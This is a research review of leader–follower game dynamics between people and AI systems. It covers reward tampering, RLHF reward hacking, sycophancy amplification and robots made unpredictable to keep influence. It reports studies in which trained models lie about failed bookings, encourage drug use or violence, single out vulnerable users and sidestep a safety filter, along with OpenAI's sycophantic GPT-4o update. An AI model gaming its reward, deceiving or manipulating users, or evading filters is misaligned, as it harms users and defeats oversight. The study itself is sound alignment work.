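and each $\theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. At the start, the reward function wrongly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects it. The agent can also change each $\theta$ itself by stepping on a particular tile.

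An agent that maximises its total reward sets both values to $+1$ and collects everything. Its early moves can affect later rewards by changing the positions of the rocks and diamonds, which is how the user wants it to earn its reward. They can also affect later rewards by changing the reward function, so the agent can gain by altering what counts as success.

The user in this example has not committed to a rule. She is willing to correct the reward function, which is sensible because it starts out wrong, but this also lets the agent influence it. If she had committed to the original function and locked the tiles, the agent would have had no reason to tamper and would have collected rocks. Committing to a feedback rule protects it from tampering even if the rule is bad.

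### When there is a next round

When a person teaches a robot repeatedly, the robot's actions today can affect what the person demonstrates tomorrow. Suppose a household robot watches its owner lay the table each morning and lays it for her each evening. If it puts the best plates on a high shelf tonight, she may use the everyday ones in tomorrow's demonstration. Whether this effect gives the robot an influence incentive depends on how the demonstration affects its payoff and whether it considers tomorrow's payoff when it acts today.

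If the robot is rewarded for matching the human's demonstration, its payoff depends directly on what she demonstrates. The robot gains when she demonstrates something easy to copy, so it has a reason to put the best plates out of reach.

If the robot's reward depends on what the human actually wants, her demonstration matters to it only as evidence that can change what it does next. In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse diagrams in which every path from a variable to the payoff passes through one of the AI's later actions. The only incentive the AI can then have is to make that variable more informative. Such a robot might leave both sets of plates within reach to see which she picks. Similarly, the maze-designing robot of Kleine Büning and colleagues chose its layouts to learn where the human wanted to go.

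The result assumes that the demonstration does not directly affect the payoff. The paperclip game breaks this assumption, because the items the human makes while teaching count towards the total. In a repeated version, the robot would also have a reason to influence what she makes.

An incentive to obtain better information can also cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences. The robot also needs a correct model of how her preferences lead to her demonstrations. The usual models assume a roughly rational user, and Everitt and colleagues note that these models do not describe data the agent has tampered with.

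Repetition matters for feedback rules as well, because raters revise them. Suppose the rater in the flattery example sets each round's $k$ as her best response to the previous round's flattery, and the AI gives each round a weight of $\delta$ relative to the one before. In the long run, the AI's best choice of flattery settles at

$$s = \frac{1.2}{3 + \delta}$$

An AI that ignores the future ($\delta = 0$) flatters by 0.4, the same amount as with no leader. As $\delta$ approaches 1, flattery falls towards 0.3, the amount the AI would choose as leader. The rater fixes her rule before the AI answers in every round, but she will revise it before the next round, so a far-sighted AI gradually takes over the lead. To keep the lead, she has to commit to her rule, including any mistakes in it, for as long as the AI plans ahead.

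### The feedback people actually give

A human leader chooses her rule by predicting how the AI will respond to it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found that people often do not teach this way. They compared simulated learners that treat rewards as something to collect with simulated learners that treat rewards as evidence about which actions the teacher considers correct.

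The difference matters when a task has several steps. Suppose an owner gives her dog a biscuit for each step along a path towards the house. A dog that takes the biscuit to mean "correct" will walk to the house, but one that just wants biscuits will walk back along the path to earn them again, and may never go inside. Ho and colleagues call this loop a positive reward cycle.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online judged every possible move by virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and keep out of a garden, and the feedback ranged from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six participants gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. One loop took the dog most of the way along the path and back through the garden. Even after the punishments for entering the garden, it earned an average of 1.20 per lap, on a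 scale where the best feedback for a single step was 1.

Three later experiments, each with 180 participants, gave people a chance to notice the problem by having them train a learner that responded to their feedback over ten short "days". They succeeded with learners that treated rewards as evidence. Learners that maximised reward stayed on the path but often went back and forth collecting rewards instead of finishing.

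Participants did not cut the rewards that these learners were exploiting any more than they did for the other learners. In one experiment, participants gave higher rewards to learners that could plan ahead than to those that learned by trial and error, and had less success teaching the planners. Learners that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train.

These participants moved first, in that each learner responded to their feedback, but they behaved more like the unresponsive rater than like the human leader in the flattery example. That leader lowers $k$ because she expects the AI to exploit it. People whose feedback rules do not anticipate exploitation benefit less from leading than the model predicts.

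The evidence is limited because the pupils were virtual dogs and, in one experiment, a virtual child, and participants had to infer from the pupil's behaviour how it used their feedback. People can also adjust their feedback somewhat. In a separate experiment, a dog did the task perfectly for seven days regardless of feedback, and participants' rewards for the intermediate steps shrank, though not to zero. The total reward for the long loop was then no longer clearly positive.

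Feedback that teaches one learner well can be exploited by another. If a learner treats rewards as evidence, they affect its payoff only through what it does next. It therefore gains nothing from collecting them, and its only incentive is to make the feedback more informative. A reward maximiser's payoff depends directly on the feedback, so it can gain by exploiting the rule that produces it.

Ho and colleagues simulated teachers with a better rule for reward maximisers. These teachers punished steps backwards or into the garden and gave a large reward only for reaching the house, and every type of learner mastered the task.

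## When both sides learn: what decides who leads

The models so far assign the roles of leader and follower in advance. When a person and a machine keep adjusting to each other, how fast each one adjusts can decide who leads. Under some conditions, the side that changes its behaviour less often becomes the leader.

### Why the slower side leads

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a decision-maker that uses an algorithm to make predictions about people, who change their behaviour to get a better prediction. Earlier work on this problem always made the decision-maker the leader. For example, a bank chooses how to score loan applicants, and the applicants respond by signing up for extra credit cards to raise their scores.

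A spam filter can lead or follow, depending on how often it retrains compared with how often spammers change their emails. If the filter stays the same for months, it leads. Spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it, so the filter's designer has to plan for their response. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. The number of clicks they get that week depends on how the filter reacts to the new emails, so they do best by choosing emails with that reaction in mind.

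In both cases, the faster side has time to reach its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore sees the results of its choices only after the other side has responded. When it chooses the best of those results, it acts as a Stackelberg leader.

People sometimes lead a platform deliberately. Zrnic and colleagues cite reports of ride-share drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back in.

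The proof assumes that each side has a unique best response and that each Stackelberg equilibrium is unique. The faster side must also make enough updates between the slower side's moves to get close to its best response. The people adapt at a fixed rate, which the decision-maker knows, so only the decision-maker can choose to be faster or slower.

Neither side has to know what the other wants, but the slower side has to learn from what happens after the other reacts. When the people are slower, Zrnic and colleagues assume they have "no regret" in the long run, meaning that their average result approaches what they would have got from the single best action, given how the decision-maker reacts to it.

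A slow decision-maker can learn to lead by trial and error. It deploys a slightly altered model, waits for people to respond, and uses the resulting loss to decide which way to change the model. If its loss after people respond is a convex function of the model, this process converges to the equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads. Convergence may take a long time, because the bound on the average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

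Başar expected the player who processes information faster to lead, but was considering a one-time race to announce a strategy. When both players keep revising their strategies, one who revises quickly doesn't commit to any strategy long enough for the other to respond to it.

### Why a decision-maker may prefer to follow

Zrnic and colleagues work out who gains from each order of play in a linear regression. In the simplest case, each person has one feature $x_0$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome to predict is equal to it. The decision-maker predicts $\theta x$ from the feature $x$ that it observes. People want a high prediction, so they all raise their feature by some amount $\mu$, up to a limit of 2. The two losses are

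$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2\theta^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = -\mu\theta$$

where $L$ is the decision-maker's average squared error, halved, and $R$ is the people's loss, which falls as the predictions rise.

When the decision-maker leads, people respond to any positive $\theta$ by using their whole budget, $\mu = 2$. The decision-maker's loss is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^2 + 2\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0.2$.

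When the people lead, they choose $\mu$ first. The decision-maker's best response is $\theta = 1/(1+\mu^2)$, so it gives the feature less weight when people manipulate it more. With this response, the people's loss is $-\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, which is lowest at $\mu = 1$, where the decision-maker sets $\theta = 0.5$.

| Leader | Manipulation $\mu$ | Weight $\theta$ | Decision-maker's loss | People's loss |
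|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Both sides prefer the people to lead. The decision-maker gains nothing from leading in this game because a small change in $\theta$ does not change how much people manipulate. Its influence term is therefore zero, and the solution is the same as the Nash equilibrium. When the people lead, their influence term is not zero. They hold back because more manipulation would make the decision-maker trust the feature less, much as the AI in the flattery example held back to keep the rater from checking more.

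If the budget is 1 or less, the order of play makes no difference, since people who lead would use all of it anyway. Zrnic and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of logistic regression, in which the faster side updated 200 times for each update by the slower side. Both sides did better when people led if the manipulation budget was large and at most half the population had a positive label. With a smaller budget, or when 90% had a positive label, the order made no difference in the long run.

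The people's restraint depends on their acting together. The model treats $\mu$ as a choice by the whole population, but one person among thousands has almost no effect on $\theta$. When everyone else chooses 1 and the weight is 0.5, someone who raises her feature by 2 instead of 1 gains 1.0 instead of 0.5. If everyone reasons this way, the population returns to the Nash equilibrium. The ride-share drivers could lead because they coordinated.

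Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides prefer to lead and can choose how fast they update, each may delay its updates to become the leader, which could prevent any interaction at all.

### People playing against an adaptive machine

Chasnov and colleagues tested the effect of speed on people using the quadratic game, whose Nash equilibrium is $(-0.2, -0.2)$ and whose human-led solution is $(0.2, 0.2)$. They ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. Each participant set $h$ by moving a cursor from side to side. The height of a bar on the screen showed her current cost, and she tried to keep it as small as possible. She never saw the machine's number, and in the first experiment the program sometimes reversed the direction of the cursor so that she could not memorise the answer.

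In the first experiment, the machine updated its number 60 times a second by moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards hers:

$$m_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,m + \alpha h$$

This is gradient descent on the machine's cost with her number held fixed, so it has no influence term. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each of seven speeds. At $\alpha = 0$ the machine stayed at $-0.2$. At $\alpha = 0.003$ it took about four seconds to close half the gap between them, and at $\alpha = 1$ it copied her immediately.

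As the machine adapted faster, play moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led solution. At the slowest speed, people's average number was not significantly different from the Nash value of $-0.2$ (p = 0.20) and was far from the human-led value of 0.2. At the fastest speed, it was not significantly different from 0.2 (p = 0.49) and was far from $-0.2$. People's costs fell as the machine got faster, so its speed gave them the leader's advantage.

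At the slow end, the machine never moves from $-0.2$, and a person's only best response is also $-0.2$, so the result shows only that people could find the lowest point of a fixed cost curve. The fast end is more interesting because people took the machine's copying into account, although they could not see its number and nobody had told them how it worked.

Participants seem to have tried a number, watched the bar, and kept what worked. When the machine copies instantly, the bar shows $c_H(h, h)$, which is lowest at 0.2. Speed alone would not have produced the shift, because if both players had followed the derivative of their own cost with the other's number held fixed, they could have settled only at the Nash equilibrium, whatever their speeds.

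The same reasoning explains why a slow machine did not end up leading. Zrnic and colleagues argue that a machine that adapts more slowly than the person is in the leader's position. If this machine had looked for the best result after she responded, it would have settled at $-0.08$, but it ignored her response, so moving slowly gained it nothing. To lead, a player has to adapt more slowly than the other and also learn from the other's reaction.

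### Two machines that learned a rule

In the other two experiments, the machine followed a rule of the form $m = Lh$, sometimes with a constant added. The machine responded to the cursor immediately but revised the rule only after each pair of 20-second trials. Both experiments began with $L = 1$, where the machine copies the person, and each had ten pairs of trials.

The machine in the second experiment estimated how people responded to it by using $m = Lh$ in one trial of each pair, adding a small constant in the other, and comparing the person's typical $h$ in the two trials. In the model, if the machine copies her number and adds 0.1, she lowers hers by 0.02. Her ideal $m$ is 0.7, so she keeps $h$ high partly to raise $m$, and she has less need to do this when the machine raises $m$ itself.

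The machine took the slope of this response, $-0.2$, and computed its best rule for a person with that slope. Since its objective favors $h$ close to zero and $h$ appears to fall when $m$ rises, it should raise $m$ and copy her more than one for one, with $L = 7/6$. But under a steeper rule she gets more $m$ for every increase in $h$, so she raises $h$. Repeating these steps leads to a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each player correctly estimates how the other responds and plays a best response to that estimate.

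The third experiment used a more direct method. The machine tried two slightly different values of $L$, compared its own costs under each, and moved $L$ in the direction that lowered them. In the model, the first revision takes $L$ from 1 to about 0.88, and the process ends at $L = 5/11$.

| Machine's method | $h$ | $m$ | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the human | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
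| Respond to her estimated slope | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjust the rule to lower its own cost | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

People's play moved towards these predictions in both experiments. After the last revision in the second experiment, the slopes of both players' responses did not differ significantly from the predictions, but their numbers still fell short of the predicted values. In the third experiment, the final numbers did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.07 for the person and 0.06 for the machine), but $L$ was still significantly above 5/11.

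The evidence for the third experiment is weaker than a sample of 20 would provide. In the 2023 preprint, the experiment's t statistics are about three times the effect sizes. Because a t statistic is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of data points, this ratio fits nine data points, not 20. A test with so few can easily miss a real difference. But Chasnov and colleagues obtained the same shift with a machine that started by ignoring the person, with nine different targets for the machine, and with cost functions that were not quadratic.

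Both machines moved faster than the person and updated their rules more slowly, but learning hurt one and helped the other. The machine that estimated her slope measured it correctly, but then treated it as fixed while changing the rule she was responding to. The machine that compared its own costs measured the full effect of changing its rule, including her adjustment to it, so it used the leader's position properly.

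### Why the rule steers people to zero

The machine in the third experiment leads a reverse Stackelberg game. Its rule lets it reach its ideal outcome, $(0, 0)$, which it could not reach by committing to a single number.

To see how, start with a person who faces the rule $m = Lh$. Changing $h$ affects her cost directly and also through the machine's reaction, so the derivative of her cost is

$$\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h} + L\,\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial m}$$

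At $h = m = 0$, the direct part is $\tfrac{2}{15}$, so raising $h$ slightly is bad for her. The derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\tfrac{22}{75}$, so a higher $m$ is good for her. She has no reason to move in either direction if the two effects cancel:

$$\tfrac{2}{15} - \tfrac{22}{75}L = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L = \tfrac{5}{11}$$

Substituting $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ into her cost function confirms that this is her best choice and not just a flat spot:

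$$c_H\left(h, \tfrac{5}{11}h\right) = \tfrac{48}{121}h^2 + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

Under this rule, any number other than zero makes the bar taller. She responds optimally and still accounts for her influence on the machine, but the machine steers her by setting how much influence she has. When the machine copied her, raising $h$ increased $m$ enough to be worthwhile. Now the machine reacts less than half as strongly, so the same move is no longer worthwhile for her.

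She does worse than when the machine copied her, but better than at the Nash equilibrium or when the machine commits to its best single number, though any benefit to her is again luck.

The car in Sadigh's experiments needed an estimate of what drivers want before it could predict their responses. This machine worked without one, by trying different rules and keeping those that lowered its own cost. Hiding people's preferences from an AI may therefore do little to stop it from influencing them, if it can run enough trials.

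The method works only if the person's cost depends on the machine's action, $m$. For a general target, the machine uses a rule that passes through the target and chooses $L$ so that the two parts of the derivative of her cost cancel there. If her cost did not depend on $m$, the second part would be zero for every $L$, and no rule could move her from the number she would choose anyway. Her cost must also curve upwards along the rule, or the target would not be her best choice.

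A patient person could take back the lead by keeping $h$ at 0.2 whatever the machine's rule. The machine's cost would then be $0.02(L - 1)^2 + 0.02$, so its revisions would move $L$ back towards 1, and her cost would approach the 0.080 she gets as leader. At first, her cost would rise from 0.096, its value when the machine steers her, to 0.112. With the step size from the experiment, it would take about eight revisions, most of the experiment, to fall below 0.096, and she would have to know that the wait was worthwhile.

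Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its rules, but add that the machine could then reason at a higher level still. They did not see such an escalation, but their participants had no particular reason to start one because they were told only to keep the bar small.

A machine can also use this kind of learning on the person's behalf. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), Isa, Ratliff and Burden aim for the outcome that minimises a cost known only to the human. The algorithm learns by observation, without first inferring the cost function. An exoskeleton could use it to adapt its assistance and reduce the energy its wearer spends walking.

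The quadratic game suggests why observation could be enough. Suppose she has settled at some point, and the machine tilts its rule around that point to react more strongly to her. If she wants a higher $m$, she now gains by raising $h$, and if she wants a lower $m$, she gains by lowering $h$. She stays where she is only if she does not want $m$ to change, which happens only at her ideal outcome. The machine can therefore learn from her response which way to move. Whether it steers her to its own optimum or to hers depends on the objective its designer gives it.

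### A follower has to notice the rule

A reactive rule gives the leader extra power only if the follower works out that the rule is reactive. Suppose the machine uses $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$, but the person treats the machine's current number as fixed and plays her ordinary best response, $h = \tfrac{1}{3}m - \tfrac{2}{15}$. Play settles at about $(h, m) = (-0.157, -0.071)$. The machine's cost there is 0.016, no better than it could get by committing to a single number, and the person's cost is 0.106.

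Participants did not have to know the formula, because they could move the cursor for 20 seconds and watch the bar. A driver approaching a merge gets only one try. If she has to infer how the car would react to something she has not done yet, a clever rule may affect her much less than the model predicts.

The interface's display can also affect whether people notice. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up in which people controlled one or two numbers and the AI adapted at one of five speeds. Some participants saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Others saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, showing what their cost would be at nearby positions if the AI's action stayed the same.

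Each version had 30 participants. With the circle, play again moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led solution as the AI got faster. Play with the grid followed the same trend, but people's choices were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium. At a middle speed, the grid was also associated with an increase in people's cost, but the circle was not.

The grid shows the direct part of the person's derivative but not the influence term. At the human-led solution, the lighter dots, which mark lower costs, lie toward the Nash equilibrium. If a person follows them, the AI reacts and her cost rises. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid when the AI was slow, because the grid's predictions then came true, and paid more attention to their current cost when the AI was fast.

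The study compared separate groups of people, and the displays differed in format as well as information, since one used size and the other used colour. Isa and colleagues also describe the shift using medians and plots, without a significance test. But the explanation fits their simulations. A simulated person who tried small changes in both directions, and let the AI make ten updates before comparing the results, showed the same shift between equilibria. The shift appeared even when the simulated person controlled 64 numbers and the AI controlled 128.

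Giving people more information can therefore cause them to lose the lead. Many tools show users what would happen if they changed one setting and everything else stayed the same. If the system behind the tool adapts to them, that forecast encourages them to act as followers.

### When people learn to anticipate a robot

In Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, the machine improved its rule over time while people only adjusted to it. When a robot instead plans the same way at every encounter, the problem is that people can learn what it will do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether a robot leader keeps its influence over someone who meets it repeatedly.

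The experiment used a simulated car that, like the one Sadigh and colleagues built, planned its actions by predicting how the driver would respond. The car's reward was lower the faster the driver went, and it lost another 10 points for a collision, so it tried to make the driver yield. Participants scored points for making progress along the road and lost points for collisions or leaving the road. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout.

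Forty-five online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose what to do from a menu. Ten others drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

| Participants | Measure | Change from first to last encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 45 online | Chose to pass the car | More often (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001) |
| 10 in person | Distance travelled along the road | Farther (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001) |

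The car influenced people at first, but they learned to ignore or avoid it. For the in-person drivers, the change was significant in all three settings. Online, it was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.248), where people had rarely yielded from the start. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that the online drivers may have thought they had the right of way there.

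People might have become better at driving in the simulator. To guard against this, Sagheb and colleagues had the in-person drivers practise without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores. The drivers might still have grown more confident around other cars. Testing a comparison group with a car that was not trying to slow them down could have measured this effect.

These results are compatible with the idea that the slower side leads, because a leader can use its position badly. The car never changed its planner, so it was as slow as a player can be. But the planner modeled the driver as responding to each plan as if she were seeing it for the first time, while she was learning to respond to the planner itself. Once she knew that the car tended to merge in front of her, she could change lanes before it did. The car had a wrong model of its follower, like the robot that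 sped up for a nurse who was not going to move any further.

Influence may also have faded because the car was working against the driver, which gave her reason to learn how to get round it. But if a car backs up at an intersection to let her go first, learning what the manoeuvre means would probably make her respond faster. In the table-clearing task of Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot's whole plan depended on the person learning from it.

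In some games, a leader can gain more against a follower who is learning than against a fully rational one, because the leader can exploit how the follower learns.

### Staying influential by being unpredictable

Sagheb and colleagues propose that a robot can keep its influence by making itself harder to anticipate. They describe three ways to change the planner:

- **Noise.** The robot adds random variation to each planned action, within limits that keep the likely reward above a threshold so that the variation does not cause a crash.
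- **Variety.** The robot earns extra reward for ending up on a path that differs from those it has taken before. The planner approximates this by the distance to the most similar earlier path.
- **Hidden aims.** The robot earns extra reward for keeping the person uncertain about part of its objective, such as whether it wants to avoid collisions.

Randomness can help a robot keep its influence even if people understand it completely. Suppose a car is trying to hold up a faster driver on a two-lane road. If it always blocks the left lane, she learns to pass on the right, but if it chooses a lane at random each time, she will guess wrong half the time, however often she has met it. The car has committed to a pair of probabilities, as Conitzer's row player did, and she gains nothing by learning them.

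Hiding the robot's aims works differently, because it depends on what the person does not know. Let $b^{i+1}$ be her belief about the hidden part of the robot's objective after encounter $i$. The robot then maximises

$$\sum_t r_R(s^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(b^{i+1})$$

where the sum is its ordinary reward over the encounter, $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much the robot values her uncertainty. The probing car of Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues earned reward for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver, while this robot earns reward for maintaining her uncertainty about it.

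A small calculation shows why this could keep her yielding. In Sagheb and colleagues' scoring, the driver loses 100 points in a collision. If passing the car safely would gain her 5 points, she should yield whenever she thinks the chance of a collision is above 5%. A car that always avoids collisions will eventually convince her that the chance is close to zero, and she will pass. To keep its influence, the car only has to keep her estimate above 5%.

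The planner now has an incentive to influence her beliefs as well as her actions. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may mislead people, and that designers normally try to make robots reveal their intentions. An ordinary Stackelberg leader has a real commitment and benefits when the follower understands it. This robot would lose its influence if she understood its objective, because it would rather avoid the collision than carry out the threat.

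Sagheb and colleagues tested the approach in driving simulations and in an experiment with a delivery drone. Participants walked across a room on a path that crossed the drone's, and the researchers measured how often people gave way to it over 25 encounters. They conclude that robots whose actions were harder to anticipate kept more of their influence.

A robot that keeps its influence succeeds by its own measure, but people may be worse off. A driver or pedestrian who cannot tell what a robot will do has to leave more room and watch it more closely. She could also misjudge a car that hides whether it will give way, and be in a crash that a predictable car would have avoided. A designer who wanted to protect people's ability to learn could make $\lambda$ negative, so that the robot is rewarded for making its aims clear. The robot would then lose any influence that depended on people not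 knowing its aims.

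## Who leads when language models are trained on human responses

Sagheb and colleagues' robots interacted repeatedly with the same people. Language models learn from people on a much larger scale. Developers collect ratings or conversations and train the model to produce answers that score better. Depending on the training method, the model's reward may come from how a person reacts to its answer, or only from a record of what people liked in the past.

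| What the model trains on | Leader | Follower | Commitment | Is a person's reaction in the model's objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen reward model | Designer | Language model | The reward model | No, only a prediction based on past ratings |
| Ratings from its own users | Language model | User | Its answer | Yes, her rating |
| Conversations with simulated users | Language model | Simulated user | Its answer | Yes, a simulated person's later messages |
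| A game between two model policies | One policy | The other policy | An answer | No, only a prediction based on past ratings |

### A frozen reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts which answer they would prefer. The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

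Garrido-Merchán treats a reward function as a commitment by its designer and applies this view to RLHF. The designer leads by choosing the reward model and the size of the penalty, and the language model follows by maximising the reward minus the penalty. Reward hacking, in which the language model exploits flaws in the reward model, is like a contractor taking advantage of a badly written contract. Freezing the reward model makes the commitment credible, because nothing the language model writes during the run can change how the reward model scores it.

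A designer can move first without making much use of that advantage. A full Stackelberg leader would try several reward models, train a language model on each, and keep the reward model that produced the best behaviour. A designer who only tries to match the raters' comparisons has not considered how a language model will exploit the reward model. The raters do not lead either, since they usually judge the answers in front of them without predicting how their judgements will affect the trained model.

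Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in those judgements affects the trained model. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief. If $r(x, y)$ is the fixed reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. On a given prompt, training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when the starting model's sycophantic answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than its other answers.

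Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer the endorsement in 60% of comparisons. The standard reward model, known as Bradley-Terry, turns this into a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If all endorsements earn the same reward and so do all corrections, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $1.5^\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Share of answers that endorse the mistake |
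|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A modest bias among raters can therefore become near-universal behaviour in the model. A similar effect occurs without further training if the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With five answers, there is a 67% chance that at least one endorses the mistake, and an answer that does will receive the highest reward whether raters favoured endorsements by 60 to 40 or by 51 to 49.

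Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. But RLHF may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of it in pretrained models, which have not been trained on ratings, although that finding did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

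People also reward these traits when they talk to the finished model. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on preferences that 1,500 people had given in 2023. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains on the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, so the dataset is the commitment. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to several models without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned models to the original, even though fine-tuning had made the models more sycophantic, relationship-seeking and wordy.

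A model can learn all of this without any incentive to influence a rater. During the training run, its reward depends only on its answers and the frozen scores, and the raters may never see those answers. It can exploit errors the raters have already made, but it cannot cause new ones. The finished model will affect its users, but their reactions come too late to affect its reward.

### When the developer collects new comparisons

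The designer's commitment lasts only until the next round of data collection. New comparisons help if the reward model predicts people's judgements badly. If it overrates a phrase that people dislike, the language model will overuse the phrase, and raters who see the new answers will mark them down.

They help much less if the raters themselves are wrong. People who like flattery, or who cannot spot a bug in a program, will repeat their mistakes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Wen and colleagues which found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead its raters on factual and coding questions.

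Collecting new comparisons also lets the language model affect the next reward model, because its answers may change what raters expect. If each run rewards only the current score, the model gains nothing by making raters more lenient for the next run, like the AI in the flattery example that gave no weight to future rounds. But if a developer tries several training methods over many rounds and keeps the one with the highest approval at the end, that choice favours methods that made raters easier to please, even though no single run rewarded this.

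### Training on users' reactions

Some developers train on feedback from the model's own users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model is then the leader and the user the follower, because the model commits to an answer before the user reacts, and training makes answers that got good reactions more likely. The model does not need to predict the user's response explicitly, because training can find these answers by trial and error, which is also how the machine learned in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment.

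We could instead describe the user's rating habits as a feedback rule and the model as the follower. If her habits never change, the model maximises the same function of its answer under either description. But she did not choose those habits to guide a model, so she is more like the unresponsive rater in the flattery example than like a human leader.

Williams and colleagues tested this kind of training with simulated users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations between the latest version of the model and simulated users, then trained the model on those conversations and the users' ratings.

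| Type of conversation | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | Lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user going ahead and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
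| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost every case. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In the conversations about trying something harmful, the model has an incentive to influence what the user does as well as how she rates the conversation. If she takes up smoking and enjoys it, for instance, she rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for every user to react like this.

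They therefore also tested therapy-style chats in which only some users would reward harmful answers. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in their chats.

Even a small minority of vulnerable users can be enough for a model to learn to give harmful answers. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one with anyone else. A model that treats everyone alike would give that answer only if more than half of its users were vulnerable. A model that can distinguish vulnerable users would give it to all of them, whatever their share, because it can avoid losing points with everyone else. A smaller group only gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

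Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit weaknesses that raters share but not those of one particular person. Williams and colleagues note that this protection weakens when raters chat with the model themselves, since the conversation reveals something about them.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy-style chats, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

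The simulated users did not learn from experience. A real traveller would eventually discover that she had no ticket and might stop trusting the model, but these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse. If the reward covered the day of the flight, the model would earn less by lying about the ticket, but it would still be rewarded for subtler steering that the user never noticed.

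Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their results show what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people reward them.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

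OpenAI was the leader here in the same sense as any designer of a reward model, because it chose the signals and their weights. Users' past ratings may have favoured agreement, and the new mix of rewards may have given those ratings too much weight. This explanation is simpler than GPT-4o having learned to change users' behaviour to earn better ratings, and the case does not show that it did. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

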